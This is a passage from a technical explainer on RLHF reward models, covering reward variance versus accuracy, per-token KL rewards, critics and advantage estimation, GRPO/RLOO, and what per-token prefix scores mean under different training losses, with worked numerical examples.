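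If the gaps between scores are all too small, an engineer can multiply every score by a constant. This doesn't help enough when a reward model clearly separates terrible responses from decent ones but gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. The same reward model may separate another policy's responses well, so the best reward model depends on the policy.

To test the theory, the team trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the models' scores were on a common scale. These are the figures for four of the reward models and for the true reward:

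| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Only the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations partly reflect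 the artificial sixth model, and six reward models are too few for precise estimates.

Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. With the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true quality.

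Other experiments found that a reward model with similar or better accuracy can train a worse policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an accurate 8-billion-parameter judge gave nearly the same high score to all four responses in each group the researchers examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge with more varied scores trained a better policy. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models with similar benchmark results. The policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward rose. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but the policies trained with two of them under PPO soon got worse.

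*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of a reward model's errors can help training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre response 60% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0.5 and 1. All other responses have a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.31. By the formula above, the push on the mediocre response is 0.114 and the push on the excellent one is 0.007, so the policy moves mainly towards the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average falls to 0.01. The push on the excellent response then rises to 0.010, and the push on the mediocre one becomes slightly negative.

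By the same formula, a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never generates has little effect. Shang and colleagues proved these results for a simplified policy with one prompt. They also designed versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by how much it should harm training. In tests on real language models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

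## How reinforcement learning uses the end-of-sequence score

The reward model scores a whole response, but the policy produces it one token at a time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in the original RLHF recipe, treats every token as a separate action and needs a reward after each one. The software therefore converts the end-of-sequence score into a list of *token rewards*.

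### The reward for each token

In standard practice, every token carries a KL charge, and the last token also receives the end score. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the rule as

r_t = −β × [log π(token_t) − log π_ref(token_t)], plus the end score if token t is the last

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the token after everything before it, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Take a response of four tokens, ending with the EOS token, with β = 0.05 and an end score of 1.2:

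| Token | Log-probability ratio | KL term | End score | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | – | −0.01 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | – | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.025 | – | −0.025 |
| 4 (EOS) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The policy gives the third token 1.65 times the probability that the reference model does, which subtracts 0.025 from the reward. It gives the second token a lower probability than the reference model does, which adds 0.005. The four rewards add up to 1.17, which is the end score minus 0.05 × 0.6. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so applying the penalty to each token gives the same total as applying it once to the whole response.

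This calculation doesn't use the reward model's prefix scores. In a real example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model gives the EOS token a score of 4.50, and the rewards at all the other tokens are KL terms. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls the reward model's output a "preference score" to distinguish it from the reward in reinforcement learning.

The KL penalty on a single token can be negative, but its average over the tokens the policy might generate is always zero or more. The total penalty therefore tends to be larger for longer responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) argues that this could prevent a model from learning to write long chains of reasoning, and adds an extra reward to compensate.

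Some projects adjust β during training. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the KL divergence and changed β by up to 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Most recent software keeps β fixed, according to Ivison and colleagues. They used 0.05 with 13-billion-parameter reward models and 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter ones, because a better reward model is harder to over-optimize.

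Rewarding every token directly can encourage a policy to write longer responses. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes an early version in which almost every token earned a reward of zero or more. The policy learned to write increasingly long responses because an extra token rarely lowered the total reward. The growth stopped when the whole reward was moved to the EOS token. Methods that split the end score among the tokens, so that the parts add up to the original, don't give this automatic bonus for length.

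### The critic and the advantage

Nearly all the reward arrives at the EOS token, although the quality of the response depends on the earlier tokens. PPO assigns them credit using a *critic*, a network that predicts, before each token, the total reward still to come. A token's *advantage* measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative advantages.

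The usual calculation is *generalized advantage estimation*:

δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλA_(t+1)

V_t is the critic's prediction before token t, and both V and A are zero after the last token. The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that arrive later. RLHF normally sets it to 1, so a reward counts in full however many tokens later it comes. The second setting, λ, controls how much the calculation relies on the critic. With some invented predictions, the four-token response gives:

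| Token | Token reward | Critic's prediction | δ (advantage if λ = 0) | Advantage if λ = 0.95 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.315 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.9 | −0.395 | 0.237 | 0.28 |
| 3 | −0.025 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.665 | 0.675 |
| 4 (EOS) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After the second token, the critic's prediction fell from 0.9 to 0.5. With λ = 0, the calculation relies on that fall, and the token gets a negative advantage. With λ = 1, it uses no later predictions and compares the reward that followed, 1.18, with the critic's earlier prediction of 0.9. A low λ reduces noise because the result depends less on how the rest of this one response turned out, but it makes the update more sensitive to the critic's errors. Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95, a common default.

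Training minimizes the squared difference between the critic's predictions and the rewards that followed. The critic outputs a number at every token, as a reward model can, but its number depends on the policy. Suppose the policy has written "Boil it for" and will finish with response A (score 1.2) half the time and response B (score −0.3) the other half. Ignoring the KL penalties, the correct prediction is 0.45. If training makes A the ending 90% of the time, the correct prediction rises to 1.05. The reward model's prefix score at "for" stays the same because neither the text nor the reward model has changed, and the standard loss never trained the reward model to predict how a response would end.

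A trained critic can still estimate values poorly at individual tokens. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the true values by having the policy complete the same partial solution to a maths problem many times. The chance of success often rose or fell sharply within a response, while the critic's predictions hardly changed.

One cause is that the final result is the training target at every position in a response. Suppose the true chances of success at two positions are 0.4 and 0.8, and the response turns out to be correct, earning a reward of 1. Predicting 0.4 and 0.8 gives an average squared error of 0.20, while predicting 0.6 at both gives 0.16. The true chances would give the lower error over many responses with the same opening, because some would fail, but a long opening rarely occurs in more than one response.

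Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training the critic at only a few widely separated positions in each response. The critic's squared error was 36% lower than with ordinary PPO at 30% of the way through a response, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. Their rewards depended only on whether an answer was correct, so the effect could be larger or smaller with preference scores.

### Starting the critic from the reward model

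A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model has already learned which responses people prefer. Huang and colleagues note that this can improve the first policy updates. Stiennon and colleagues also kept the critic's parameters separate from the policy's, because the critic's updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training.

At first, though, such a critic makes the same predictions as the reward model. For the summary that begins "Been with GF", the reward model's output was −4.87 after the first token and 0.24 after the question mark, and the end score was 0.65. With these outputs as the critic's starting values, λ = 1 and no KL penalty, the second token gets an advantage of 5.52 and the EOS token gets 0.41. The second token gets over thirteen times as much credit only because the reward model gives low numbers to unfinished text.

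*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found this bias in a model learning to solve maths problems with long written reasoning. Early tokens had inflated advantages, and the policy's responses quickly became much shorter and less accurate. As a remedy, the researchers froze the policy, let it generate responses, and trained the critic on the results before reinforcement learning began. After this *value pretraining*, the responses no longer collapsed in length.

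Yuan and colleagues also found that the end score has less direct influence on earlier tokens. Its direct weight in the estimate for a token is multiplied by λ for each step back from the end. With λ = 0.95, the weight is 7% at the start of a 53-token summary and 0.6% at a distance of 100 tokens. The critic is supposed to make up for this loss, but it learned from the same weakened signal. They therefore used λ = 1 to calculate the critic's training targets and kept a lower λ for the policy.

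Ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Value pretraining raised this to 29.4%, and adding the separate λ values raised it to 41.9%. In these experiments, rewards came from an answer checker and responses were far longer than a typical chat reply, so both problems may be less severe in RLHF on short responses. *VAPO* (2025) adopts both changes for long reasoning tasks.

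### Responses that stop too early

Responses have a length limit during training, and some reach it before the policy produces an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The reward model's standard loss uses only the output at the EOS token, so the scores of these responses are undefined. The software gives them a fixed low score.

Huang and colleagues call this the "EOS trick". Their policy always generates 53 tokens, and the software replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding. They trace their penalty of −1 to Ziegler's work and suspect that Stiennon and colleagues used it too, because summaries from the original model always ended in time. Ivison and colleagues use a larger penalty, such as −10. If the four-token response above had stopped after its third token, that token's reward would be −1.025 with the smaller penalty and −10.025 with the larger one.

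The penalty also trains the policy to finish within the limit, but only if ordinary responses score higher than the penalty. A penalty of −1 would fail if the policy's summaries scored −3.42, as the fine-tuned model's summary of the post about a crush did. Ivison and colleagues don't normalize their scores, so they can't assume that an average response scores about zero, and a penalty of −10 is safer for them.

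### Whitening and clipping

PPO software commonly *whitens* the advantages of all the tokens in a batch, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's whitened advantage is positive only if its original advantage was above the batch average. If the four tokens in the example were the whole batch, their average advantage with λ = 0.95 would be 0.354. Only the third token's advantage is above that, so training would push down the probabilities of the other three, although all four advantages were positive before whitening.

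Whitening the token rewards before calculating advantages is optional. The version that Huang and colleagues describe subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and then adds the average back. In the example, it turns the rewards −0.01, 0.005, −0.025 and 1.2 into −0.28, −0.26, −0.31 and 2.02. The first three tokens now have rewards of about −0.3, although their KL penalties were close to zero. Whitening makes a reward of zero negative whenever the average reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1.

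That may explain why their policies wrote shorter summaries with reward whitening and won fewer comparisons against human-written ones. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well. Ivison and colleagues leave out reward whitening.

Clipping sets limits on a number. PPO clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy generated the response. With the common setting of 0.2, once the update has raised a good token's probability by 20%, raising it further doesn't improve the objective on that batch. Many implementations limit changes in the critic's predictions in a similar way. An engineer can also clip the end-of-sequence score. With limits of −5 and 5, scores of 6 and 9 both become 5. This limits the effect of one extreme score, but training then no longer rewards the policy more for the response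 that scored 9.

### Methods without a critic

A critic is often as large as the policy, and PPO may need four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit, describes accurate critics as notoriously hard to train. Several methods therefore replace the critic's predictions with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

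REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) generates k responses to a prompt. It subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other k − 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For four responses to the egg question, the results are:

| End score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
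| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| −0.3 | −0.93 | −1.08 |

The open-source reinforcement learning library verl copies the number to every token of the response. Under RLOO, "ten" and "it" in response A both get 1.07. The end score's arbitrary offset for each prompt cancels out.

Apart from the division, the two methods differ only by a constant factor, 4/3 for four responses, which matters less. Shrinking all the scores to a hundredth of their size would leave the GRPO advantages almost unchanged, so small gaps between scores no longer slow the policy's learning. But if four responses are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, GRPO enlarges those differences just as much. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* about rewards that can take any value, as preference scores can. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

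### Is a response one action or many?

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that RLHF should treat the whole response as a single action, because the reward model scores only complete responses. There is also less need for a critic, which is usually added to reduce noise in the updates, because a fine-tuned language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step.

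In the four-token example, the total reward from each token onwards is nearly the same, at 1.17, 1.18, 1.175 and 1.2. This is why the choice of action makes little difference by itself. Treating the tokens separately matters mainly if the critic's predictions differ between them.

In tests of PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, Ahmadian and colleagues found that the reward rose as they relied less on the critic, from λ = 0 through 0.5 and 0.95 to 1. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. They then compared whole methods, with GPT-4 judging how often the policy's response beat a reference response:

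| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, one action per response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient, one action per token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Comparing the second and third rows is the closest test of the claim about actions, and their results are almost equal in two of the three set-ups. This supports the view that one action is enough, but not that it is much better. RLOO has a larger lead, but it also compares several responses per prompt.

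PPO's results seem too poor to represent the method fairly. Its Llama policy's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so something probably went wrong in training. Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly better than direct preference optimization on all five datasets they tried, by an average of 0.7 points across a range of benchmarks. On one of the five, the same Anthropic data, the two methods scored almost the same (57.9 and 57.8).

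*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) also attributes PPO's weak results to a mismatch between a score for the whole response and an algorithm built for separate steps. It proposes the opposite remedy, giving PPO an informative reward at every token.

Later work on long reasoning tasks makes critics look more useful. After Yuan and colleagues fixed their critic, PPO solved 48.8% of the examination problems, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. They also found that λ = 1 worked worse than λ = 0.99 for updating the policy, scoring 29.4% compared with 41.9% in a shorter set-up. This contradicts the result on dialogues, perhaps because updates are noisier when responses run to thousands of tokens. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) likewise treats the move away from critics as a sign that existing critics are too inaccurate rather than that critics are unnecessary.

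Wei and colleagues offer the best explanation so far of why the comparisons disagree. They varied the number of responses per update across more than 1,200 training runs. A critic reduces noise but adds its own errors. A larger batch also reduces noise but can't remove those errors, so the critic should help most when batches are small.

In these tests, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as batches grew. On maths problems, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, in which a model issues commands to a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. On these longer tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the computation.

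All these later tests used automatic checks of the result instead of preference scores. The critics in Wei and colleagues' experiments also received information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer, which open-ended requests don't have. For chat replies of ordinary length scored by a reward model, leaving out the critic is still reasonable, especially with large batches.

### Choosing the best of several responses

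Best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring of n responses, needs no per-token rewards. It doesn't change the policy, so every answer takes n times as much compute to generate.

Ivison and colleagues tested two reward models trained on the same data, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Best-of-n raised a fine-tuned model's average benchmark score by 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and by 10.3 points with the larger one. Policies trained with PPO against the same reward models averaged 62.2 and 62.8, respectively. The best-of-n and PPO averages aren't directly comparable, but using the larger reward model clearly made less difference in PPO than in best-of-n, in line with the results of Malik and colleagues.

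*Rejection sampling* trains the improvement into the policy by fine-tuning it on the selected responses with the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Engineers can then repeat the process with the improved policy. Ahmadian and colleagues tested RAFT, a version that keeps only the best response to each prompt. With four responses per prompt, RAFT won 73.2% of the comparisons on Reddit summaries, better than PPO but below RLOO's 77.9%. On the dialogues, it came within two percentage points of RLOO.

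RAFT trains the policy only on the responses it keeps, whereas RLOO also pushes the policy away from responses that scored below the others. RAFT therefore depends heavily on the reward model giving the best response the highest score. When Ahmadian and colleagues added large random errors to the scores, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's.

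## What per-token scores mean under each training loss

The meaning of a prefix score depends on the training loss, which determines which positions have a target and what that target is. Scores from different reward models look alike because the same kind of output layer computes them all. A prefix score of 2 might be a by-product of training that set no target at that position. In a model trained to check maths solutions, it might mean an 88% chance that the solution will reach the right answer.

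### A loss on the end scores only

The standard loss, −log σ(chosen end score − rejected end score), is *sequence-wise*, meaning it uses only the two end scores. For example, zpn's code in *gpt-j-reward-model / modeling_rewards.py* runs the head at every position but computes the loss using only each text's score at the first padding or EOS token. The other scores don't affect the loss indirectly either, because the end position in a transformer's last layer attends to vectors from the layer below, and the last layer's output at earlier positions goes only to the head.

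*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may give an unfinished text any score. The proof treats a text's score as the sum of one reward per token, so the score of a complete four-token response gives one equation with four unknowns. For example, the rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 add up to 1, and so do 4, −10, 4 and 3. The prefix scores are the running totals, which are 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the first case and 4, −6, −2 and 1 in the second.

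The table shows two scorers that use these totals for a chosen response. Both responses begin with the same token, so their first scores must be equal.

| Token | Scorer 1, chosen | Scorer 1, rejected | Scorer 2, chosen | Scorer 2, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| 4 (EOS) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both scorers have a gap of 2 at the end, which gives a loss of 0.127, so training does not favor one over the other. Scorer 1 favors neither response until the EOS token. Scorer 2 scores the rejected response higher at every token where the responses differ, until the order reverses at the end. Rashid and colleagues use a scorer like the first as their example and point out that using it to steer a language model token by token would change nothing before the last token.

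The theorem leaves open what a trained network will do. A network can't set each prefix score independently, because one set of weights computes them all. If the head gives weight to a feature that marks a definite quantity, and the hidden state at "minutes" already contains that feature, the score there will reflect it too. Training responses also vary in length, so the head has to work at many positions. When software cuts a long response short, its end score falls on unfinished text, so the loss trains some prefix scores directly. But nearly all the trained scores are at EOS tokens, and the network could compute the relevant features only at those tokens.

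### How informative the untrained scores are

Several groups have tested this by scoring part of a response and comparing the result with the same reward model's score for the whole response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third, on 50 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The score after the first block therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the final scores. Some of the rise in correlation is unavoidable, because a longer opening makes up more of the response.

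*InCo-DPO* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and its final score. This figure is probably too high. If a response is shorter than 100 tokens, the two scores are identical because they cover the same text. The calculation also seems to combine responses to many prompts, and each prompt shifts both scores by the same arbitrary amount. If the variance between prompts is 4 and the variance among responses to one prompt is 1, the correlation will be 0.8 even if partial scores are useless for ranking responses to the same prompt.

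Measuring the correlation separately for each prompt avoids the second problem. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) did this for 100 prompts and still found a positive relationship between partial and final scores. *TreeBoN* (2024), however, tracked a different reward model's scores sentence by sentence and called those for partial responses "chaotic and not accurate". They fluctuated so much that a response with a low partial score could still finish with a very high one. Both findings can be true because partial and final scores can correlate across many responses even if the scores fluctuate widely within individual responses.

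All four of these tests compare a reward model with itself, but Rashid and colleagues compared one with people. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries, left a quarter of them whole and cut the others to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries but only 50%, 43% and 50% on the shortened ones, which is no better than guessing. These percentages are very rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length. Random guessing would match people on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. The people may also have been guessing, because a quarter of a summary gives them little to judge.

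The result can also depend on how the software scores a partial response. If the software adds an EOS token after "Boil it for ten", it gets the end score for a complete answer that stops there, not the prefix score at "ten". The end score should be low because the answer is bad if it stops there, even if the sentence could have continued well.

Together, the tests suggest that untrained prefix scores often carry some information about the end score, mostly late in a response, and that the amount varies between reward models. Anyone who wants to rely on these scores has to measure how informative they are for the model in question.

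### A pairwise loss at every position

Some software trains the earlier scores as well. The Chinese-language code guide *DeepSpeed-Chat RLHF 阶段代码解读(1)* reproduces the reward model code from DeepSpeed-Chat, and a copy of the fine-tuning library llmtuner on GitVerse, a code-hosting site, has almost the same loss. For each pair, the code finds the first position d at which the two texts differ and the end e of the longer one. It then applies the pairwise loss at every position from d to e and takes the average:

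loss = −(1 / number of positions) × Σ log σ(chosen score_t − rejected score_t), for t = d to e

This is the *token-wise* loss. Suppose two responses differ at three positions, and the chosen response leads by 0.1, 0.9 and 2:

| Position | Gap | Loss | Size of gradient | Share after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First difference | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.475 | 0.158 |
| Next token | 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.289 | 0.096 |
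| EOS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.040 |

The average loss is 0.371, compared with 0.127 for the sequence-wise loss on the same scores. The gradient is largest at the first difference, where the responses have barely begun to diverge and there is the least evidence about which is better. The gap at the EOS token is the only one that matters if people use the end scores, but its gradient is a third of what it would be under the sequence-wise loss. In a pair with 200 differing positions, it would be one two-hundredth.

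The loss also pairs tokens by position, whatever they are. For the two answers about boiling an egg, it compares eleven positions, including these:

| Position in the response | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ten | a |
| 8 | cool | it |
| 12 | water | EOS |
| 13 | full stop | padding |
| 14 | EOS | padding |

Each score depends on all the text up to that token, so comparing the scores at "cool" and "it" means comparing "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool" with "Boil it for a while, until it". But two responses may not have made equal progress after the same number of tokens. If the better response opens with a sentence of background, the loss still requires it to score higher during that sentence.

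Including padding in the loss is a more serious flaw. According to a comment in both codebases, the loss covers only "the different tokens before padding", but the code continues to the end of the longer response. At positions 13 and 14, it compares response A's scores with scores the network computed at response B's padding tokens. Those padding scores can still contain information about response B, because a padding position can attend to the text before it, but nobody uses them after training. If people usually prefer the longer response, the network can also reduce its loss by giving padding a low score, without learning anything about quality.

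The loss compares the two end scores only when the responses have the same length. In the egg example, B's end score is compared with A's score at "water", and A's end score is compared with padding. Suppose a network adds 3 to its score at the twelfth token of every response. The loss doesn't change, because each term compares two scores at the same position and the 3 cancels out. But B's end score, which is at the twelfth token, rises by 3 and A's doesn't, which could reverse their order. The shared weights make such a jump at a single position unlikely. A network can more easily produce scores that drift gradually with length, and the loss doesn't prevent that either.

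The guide gives an example of the mismatch from a small language model with a new, untrained head. The chosen response is a line of poetry, and the rejected one is much shorter. The end scores are 0.0040 for the chosen response and 0.2623 for the rejected one. This is the wrong order, and the sequence-wise loss would be 0.831. The token-wise loss is only 0.4015, well below the 0.693 that equal scores would give. Other positions must be lowering the average, and in most of them the rejected response probably has only padding.

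Both codebases still report the score at the last token before the padding as the response's score. In DeepSpeed-Chat, the variable that holds this score has "mean" in its name, although it isn't a mean. The guide suggests an alternative loss that uses only the last compared position, and says that either version should work. But that position is the end of the longer response, so when the lengths differ, the alternative would compare the longer response's final score with a score at padding in the shorter one. To get the standard loss, the code has to find the end of each response separately.

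A user can't tell from a reward model's output which loss its developers chose. The DeepSpeed-Chat model that zen-E published returns "values" at every token and was most likely trained with the token-wise loss. A Safe-RLHF model returns "scores" in the same form. PaddleNLP's guide attributes its default values, including the sequence-wise loss, to PKU-Alignment. If Beaver's reward model used that default, its 27 scores before the last one never had a training target. The `loss_type` setting in the training configuration would show which loss was used.

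### What a trained prefix score estimates

Rashid and colleagues propose training on prefixes deliberately, with a separate pairwise loss for each length i:

loss_i = −log σ(score of the chosen response's first i tokens − score of the rejected response's first i tokens)

They pad the shorter response here too. In a causal network, training this way is almost the same as using the token-wise loss. The main difference is that they train on a random sample of prefixes, 1.5 to 2 times as many as there are full pairs, instead of on every position. Their analysis therefore also helps explain DeepSpeed-Chat's scores.

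Both losses assume that the opening of a preferred response is better than the opening of a rejected one. Nobody judged the openings, and Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people would find them hard to compare. They prove that the resulting scores nevertheless have a definite meaning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network,

σ(score of opening 1 − score of opening 2) = the probability, in the preference data, that a response starting with opening 1 beats a response starting with opening 2

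With unlimited data, minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the preferences in the data and the model's predictions. If the network can match the data exactly, the minimum divergence is zero, so the model's predictions equal the preferences in the data.

Suppose 100 training pairs compare a response starting "Boil it for ten" with one starting "Boil it for a", and people preferred the first in 73 of them. Training will then bring the score at "ten" to about 1 above the score at "a". This gap reflects everything that came later in those responses, such as the advice about cold water. A prefix score under this loss therefore estimates how likely an opening is to belong to the preferred response.

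This reading is limited because the loss compares only openings of equal length, although the theorem allows different lengths. As with the token-wise loss, adding a constant to every score at one length doesn't change the loss. The difference between the scores at "ten" and "a" therefore has a meaning, but the change from "for" to "ten" within one response strictly doesn't. Displays that colour each word by how much it raised or lowered the score rely on this within-response change.

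The other limit is that one score per opening may not be able to reproduce the data, however large the network is. Suppose complete responses follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Opening P leads equally often to responses that score 3 and −3, opening Q always leads to a score of 0, and opening R always leads to a score of 1. P and Q then win equally often against each other, so the model would have to give them equal scores. R beats Q 73% of the time, and equal scores would mean that R also beats P 73% of the time, but the actual rate is only 55%. The trained scores will be a compromise because win rates averaged over different endings don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

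*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) treats the labels of short openings as less reliable. It trains on partial responses but uses a reward model trained on full responses as a reference, to keep the new scores close to human preferences. It removes some partial pairs from the data and gives less weight to pairs with similar scores, which are usually short openings. These changes reduce how strongly the plain token-wise loss pushes scores apart at the first token where the two responses differ.

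### The best continuation and the average one

An opening that often loses in the data may still be the start of the best possible response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, show this with three comparisons. In terms of the egg question, suppose the data contain these results:

| Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Boil it for ten minutes | Boil it for a while |
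| Boil it for a while | Boil it for ten hours |
| Boil it for a while | Boil it for ten seconds |

The best answer and the two worst all start with "Boil it for ten". Responses with that opening win one comparison in three, so training on prefixes gives it a score 0.69 lower than "Boil it for a". A program that used these scores to choose the next word would pick "a" and miss the best answer. The lower score correctly summarizes the data, but it depends on how often the dataset includes bad endings. If the two worst answers were removed, "Boil it for ten" would score higher than "Boil it for a".

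In their alternative definition, the score of an opening is the score of the best complete response that could follow it. Trying every possible continuation is impossible, so they use a rule that links neighbouring tokens:

score of an opening = the highest score that any single next token can give

At the EOS token, the score is the ordinary end score. If the rule holds at every earlier step, each opening has the score of its best ending. Training alternates between the standard loss on complete pairs and a second loss, which is half the squared difference between the two sides of the rule. The second loss needs only openings from the chosen responses, without preference labels.

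To find the highest-scoring next token, an ordinary reward model would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary. Rashid and colleagues avoid this by giving their network one output per vocabulary token, like a language model, so a single run scores every possible next token.

Under this definition, the score cannot rise as a response gets longer. It stays level while the best ending is still possible and falls when a token rules that ending out. If response A, with a score of 1.2, is the best possible answer, then "Boil it for" scores 1.2 and so does every later opening of A. If the best answer that starts "Boil it for a" scores −0.3, choosing "a" lowers the score by 1.5. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training and a flexible enough network, no other opening scores higher than an opening of the best response. In practice, the highest of many imperfect scores is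 likely to be too high, so the "best" ending may be one that the reward model overrates.

Another common definition of a prefix's score is the average score of the responses that a particular language model would produce by continuing it. *Controlled decoding*, a method by Mudgal and colleagues, trains prefix scores towards this average, much as a critic in reinforcement learning is trained for its policy. Rashid and colleagues argue against using the average with an example in which one prefix leads with equal probability to responses that score 6 and −6, and another always leads to a response that scores 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the second prefix scores higher, although only the first can lead to the best response.

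They argue that a score meant to improve a language model shouldn't depend on that model's habits. This is convincing if the scores will also guide the rest of the response, because they can then steer the model towards the ending that scores 6. If the language model will finish the response alone, the average is the right score to use, and choosing the first opening would lower the expected score by 4. Training on preference data from the same responses would give a third result, with almost equal scores for the two openings, because responses with the first opening would win 44% of the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula.

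### Outcome reward models

In mathematics, a response has a final answer that is either right or wrong. An *outcome reward model* learns from this and doesn't need pairs. Each solution has a label r, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training copies that label to every token of the solution. The logistic function turns the head's output at token t into a probability p_t, and the loss is the average over the solution's T tokens:

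loss = −(1/T) × Σ [r log p_t + (1 − r) log(1 − p_t)]

Suppose the probabilities at three tokens are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the answer is correct, the losses are 0.693, 0.357 and 0.105, which average 0.385. If it is wrong, they are 0.693, 1.204 and 2.303, which average 1.400.

Lambert traces the idea to Karl Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 trained *verifiers* to check solutions to school maths problems. By default, the verifier made a prediction after every token, rather than just one after the whole solution. They thought the extra predictions would encourage it to judge the reasoning throughout. Its head had only two parameters, one to multiply the language model's own output and one to add to it. They also kept training the network to predict the next token, which later work mostly stopped doing.

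With enough data, the score at an earlier token here estimates the probability that a solution starting with the tokens so far will end in the right answer. Unlike a pairwise score, it has a meaningful zero (a 50% chance), so scores for different problems are comparable. The probability refers to the solutions in the training data. If a weak language model wrote them, the estimates may be too low when a stronger model continues from the same opening. A critic has a similar target, but its training data come from the policy as it changes.

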